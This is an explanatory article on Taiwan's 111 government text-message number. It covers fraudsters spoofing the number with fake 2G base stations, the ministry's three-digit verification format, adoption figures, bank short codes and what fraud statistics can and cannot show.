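Fraudsters copied the 111 number, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs responded in June 2025 by changing the format of its texts. By the end of that year, public bodies had sent more than 100 million texts from 111. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people now fall for fake government messages, and officials were still warning about them in August 2026.

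### Complaints about strange links

In early November 2024, people complained that texts from 111 linked to non-government websites, and suspected that fraudsters had broken into the 111 platform. According to a Central News Agency report relayed on Cofacts, the ministry said it had found no sign of a break-in, phone companies were already blocking texts that forged the number, and it would look for other ways the texts could have been faked. The volunteer who posted this reply on Cofacts suggested that a fake base station could be one.

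Some of the suspicious texts may have been real, because a genuine text could also link to an unfamiliar website. Academia Sinica's genuine survey text had used a link outside gov.tw a year earlier.

The volunteer's suggestion fits a case that became public in May 2025. Tsai Chi-chang, a governing-party legislator, told a committee that police had cracked down on a fraud ring in southern Taiwan that sent "111" texts from fake base stations, the Taipei Times reported. In June the ministry also blamed fake base stations. Neither account links the ring to the November 2024 texts.

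The Ministry of Digital Affairs was slow to give up its promise that nobody could imitate the number. In January 2025, two months after the complaints, it still wrote in a report to the legislature that the phone companies' checks made forgery impossible.

### Why the phone companies' block did not apply

A text from a fake base station never passes through the phone company's network, so the company cannot block it. The method relies on 2G, an old mobile standard in which phones do not check whether a network is genuine.

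Fraudsters were using fake base stations before 111 existed. A judgment from the Tainan District Court (臺灣臺南地方法院) describes a man who joined a fraud ring in April 2023 and drove around with a fake base station in his car. The court gave him a suspended two-year sentence and ordered him to compensate victims. In summer 2023, around the time Tang announced 111, the telecoms regulator (NCC) was already dealing with the weakness. It told phone makers to add a 2G switch to phones sold in Taiwan and to leave it off by default, according to a reply on Cofacts.

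A fake station reaches only nearby phones, so somebody has to carry it through crowded places, and its signal can give it away. The Nation's *South Korean man arrested in Bangkok for allegedly sending false SMS messages* (2025) describes how telecom engineers and police tracked a moving car by its signals. The driver said that a Chinese national paid him a daily wage to work busy commercial areas. About two weeks later, The Vibes' *Police, MCMC dismantle mobile SMS scam syndicate* (2025) reported that Malaysian authorities had caught someone operating such equipment from a vehicle near a large shopping mall in Kuala Lumpur.

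A fraudster who wants to display 111 therefore needs special equipment and a driver who risks arrest, whereas sending an ordinary fake water bill takes only a list of phone numbers. The phone companies' block probably makes the number harder to copy on a large scale. Sender registers such as Australia's have the same gap, since they also depend on carriers checking the texts they handle.

### Turning off 2G

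Taiwan's phone companies had closed their 2G stations by 2017, so a phone in Taiwan that shows a 2G signal has almost certainly connected to a fake station. People lose nothing at home by switching 2G off, though they may need it abroad.

How easily people can protect themselves from fake 2G base stations depends on their phone. Taipower's undated advice to customers, *用戶防範偽2G基地台對策*, directs owners of Google Pixel phones to a setting that disables 2G and recommends an app for other recent Android phones. Chunghwa Telecom customers could install the company's app, which detects fake stations. Taipower lists no setting for iPhones and tells their owners to be alert if their signal suddenly drops to 2G.

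At the May 2025 committee meeting, the NCC's acting chairman, Chen Chung-shu, described a more automatic solution. New Android models approved from 1 May would come with 2G reception turned off. iPhones would stop receiving 2G texts through system updates, which he expected to be complete by the end of 2025. He said phones approved before September 2023 could still receive the texts, and some older models might not support an update. The Taipei Times also reported that makers had been required since September 2023 to turn off 2G reception. The May 2025 deadline for Android suggests that the earlier requirement had not fully worked.

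### Three digits and an agency name

The ministry's own response works on any phone. Since June 2025, more than a year after Tang left office, each text from 111 has started with the last three digits of the recipient's phone number and the name of the agency. The National Immigration Agency's *Frequent scam text messages* gives the example of a text from the Taipei City Motor Vehicles Office to a number ending in 123, which would start "123-Taipei City Motor Vehicles Office". Recipients can check the digits and the agency name as well as the number 111 itself.

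The digits are useful because a fake base station sends to whoever is nearby, and its operator usually doesn't know their numbers. Three digits have 1,000 possible combinations, so a guess is right for about one recipient in 1,000. If a fraudster sends a text starting with "123" to 10,000 phones, about 9,990 people will see the wrong digits.

Wrong digits help only people who know to check them. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 do. About 2,997 of them will notice the mistake, while the other three or so will happen to see the right digits. The remaining 7,000 people won't look. Leaving the digits out would also alert only people who check for them.

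A fraudster who texts from a list of phone numbers can have a computer insert the last three digits of each number into the message. But that fraudster has to go through the phone companies, which block outsiders from using the 111 label. The two checks therefore cover different attacks, and passing both is much better evidence that a text is real than passing either alone. Both would fail against a fraudster who had a fake base station and also knew the numbers of the phones around it.

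The agency name adds little protection against forgery, since anyone can type it. Its main use is to tell the recipient whom to call.

Tang later described the 111 service as "a blue checkmark for public communication", after the symbol social media platforms put beside verified accounts. Tang said the format proves that "the sender knows who you are" and that the network guarantees who the sender is. Both claims go too far. The digits show only that the sender knows or has guessed the end of a phone number, which a fraudster can get from a leaked customer list. The network can guarantee who the sender is only when the phone is connected to the real network, and the fake base stations connected phones to a false one.

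The comparison with a checkmark is also misleading because the phone does not verify the digits or the agency name in a 111 text. They are ordinary words in the message, so the recipient has to verify them. A social media platform adds a checkmark itself, outside the part of the page that an account holder can edit.

### 100 million messages, a year late

In early 2024 the ministry forecast that agencies would send 100 million texts from 111 by the end of that year. They reached that total about a year later.

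| Date | Public bodies using 111 | Texts sent since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Not given | 80,111 | Taipei Times |
| End of January 2024 | 24 | 4.32 million | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| End of December 2024 | 376 | 64.36 million | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Mid-2025 | More than 500 | More than 60 million | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| End of December 2025 | More than 600 | More than 100 million | Ministry of Digital Affairs |

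The mid-2025 figure must be rounded down or out of date, because the total had already passed 64 million six months earlier.

Growth in the number of texts also seems to have slowed. Agencies sent at least 60 million in 2024. If the cumulative total at the end of 2025 was only slightly above 100 million, they sent about 36 million that year, even though the number of agencies using 111 had grown by more than half. The later users may be smaller bodies with fewer people to text.

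The total is still large, more than four texts for each of Taiwan's 23 million people, so most adults have probably seen the number. The gov.tw short links have been used on a similar scale, more than 110 million times by the end of 2025, according to the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature. Agencies had created more than 45,000 of them by then. The ministry expected 120 million uses in 2026. If that figure is a running total, growth would be much slower.

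None of these figures shows how many texts public bodies still send from other numbers, so it is unclear how suspicious people should be of an official-looking text that doesn't come from 111.

### Short codes for private banks

State-run banks could use 111, but private banks, which fraudsters also imitated, could not. In March 2024, after questions from legislators, the NCC said that private banks could apply for their own short codes. The Taipei Times reported a preliminary agreement with phone companies and text distributors that each bank's short code would be 68 followed by its existing three-digit bank code. Taipei Fubon Bank, whose bank code is 012, could text from 68012. A trial was possible the following month.

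The pattern avoids the main problem with separate codes, which is having to remember a long list, because customers can work out a bank's number from a code they may already use for transfers. Each bank would have only one number and could not pass it on to unrelated third parties. But the scheme was voluntary, and the NCC left prices to the banks and phone companies. Customers would therefore have to check whether their bank had joined before treating a text from another number as fake. Fake base stations could presumably copy these codes as easily as 111, and the banks' plan did not include anything like the three digits.

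### Complaints in the legislature

Legislators were dissatisfied with the Ministry of Digital Affairs' contribution to fighting fraud. Their complaint appears at the start of the ministry's January 2025 report but probably dates from 2023, since it describes that year's anti-fraud plan as new. They noted that fraud cases had risen 21% in the first five months of the year, to 13,363, and that the ministry had "no presence". The plan mentioned the interior ministry 127 times, the justice ministry 99 times and the digital ministry 10 times. The only contribution they found memorable was the short-code platform. They demanded quarterly public reports on results.

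Counting mentions is a crude way to measure a ministry's work, as the legislators partly conceded by calling it a rough guide. If the complaint dates from 2023, the rise in fraud also came before 111 started, so it isn't evidence against 111. But the demand for results was fair, and the ministry met it better for some measures than for others. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that scams involving prepaid game credit fell from a peak of 1,600 cases a month in 2023 to about 100 in December 2024, while for 111 it reported the number of users and texts sent.

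### What the fraud figures can show

Comparing text scams impersonating the government before and after late September 2023, when the ministry began its trial of 111, would be a better test of how much fraud the number prevented than counting the texts sent from it.

Two broader figures for fraud-related texts differ by more than 90%, but they can't show a fall because they measure different things. President Tsai's figure of 6.89 million, for the first nine months of 2023, was for texts that the authorities had stopped. The NCC figure reported by the Taipei Times, more than 400,000 in 2024 up to October, was for texts that had been distributed.

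Police figures are a closer measure, because the New Taipei police treat impersonation of an agency or official as a separate type of fraud. It was not among the three most common types in 2024. The third most common made up 7.92% of the city's 23,082 cases, so impersonation accounted for fewer than about 1,830. The category's name does not limit it to texts, and police might put a fake water bill that steals card details in a different category.

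Even a clear fall in impersonation after 2023 would have several possible causes. From 18 November 2024, for instance, businesses had to register with phone companies before they could text links or phone numbers. A text holds only about 80 Chinese characters, so scammers often need a link to a web page to tell the rest of their story. The registration rule could reduce fake government texts even without 111.

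Police have published a more direct result for another scam, in which fraudsters ask people to "help vote" in a contest and then steal their accounts on LINE, Taiwan's main messaging app. Monthly cases fell by more than 90% after police began collecting reported links every day and having them blocked, according to 中央社's *幫忙投票成釣魚陷阱 刑事局源頭防堵月均案降逾9成* (2026). This figure measures the crime that the blocking was meant to stop, though the fraudsters may have switched to other scams.

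### Fakes that ignore the number

Many fraudsters have not copied 111. In 2025, when the government was planning to pay everyone NT$10,000 from surplus tax revenue, a fake text invited people to apply. It came from an ordinary-looking number starting with +886 800 and linked to cdic-gov.com. A volunteer on Cofacts found that the domain had been registered that July. Anyone who checked either the number or the link could have spotted the fake.

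Similar scams continued in 2026. At the end of July, 三立新聞網's *簡訊通知發票中2千元！她見「1畫面」急停手 釣苦主：資料沒送就噴4萬* described fake notices from the finance ministry about prizes in Taiwan's lottery for shop receipts. The notices asked for a credit card number to pay out the winnings, and one person reported losing NT$40,000 before submitting the form. On 4 August the ministry's cybersecurity agency warned of malicious texts and phone calls in the name of government bodies, 中央社 reported. The 111 number cannot help with the calls. Like Taiwan Water before 111 existed, the agency listed things it never does, such as texting people to download software.

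After the three-part check began, the Taipei City Motor Vehicles Office said that texts impersonating agencies were increasing, but it gave no figures. Monthly reports of scam websites peaked at 3,133 in 2024 and 17,326 in 2025, then reached 33,201 in May 2026, according to ministry figures cited by the e-commerce consultant 張 (2026) in *【防詐新規】數發部聯手5業者，封鎖前先警示*. The reporting service was still in public testing in 2024, so part of the rise probably comes from more people using it.

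The sites in those reports mostly imitated shops, delivery services, payment companies and LINE. 張 argues that fraudsters have shifted from posing as banks and government agencies to posing as online sellers because they go where the money is. If that is right, government impersonation may have become a smaller share of fraud for reasons unrelated to 111. But 111 could also have contributed by making agencies harder to imitate than shops, which have no shared number.
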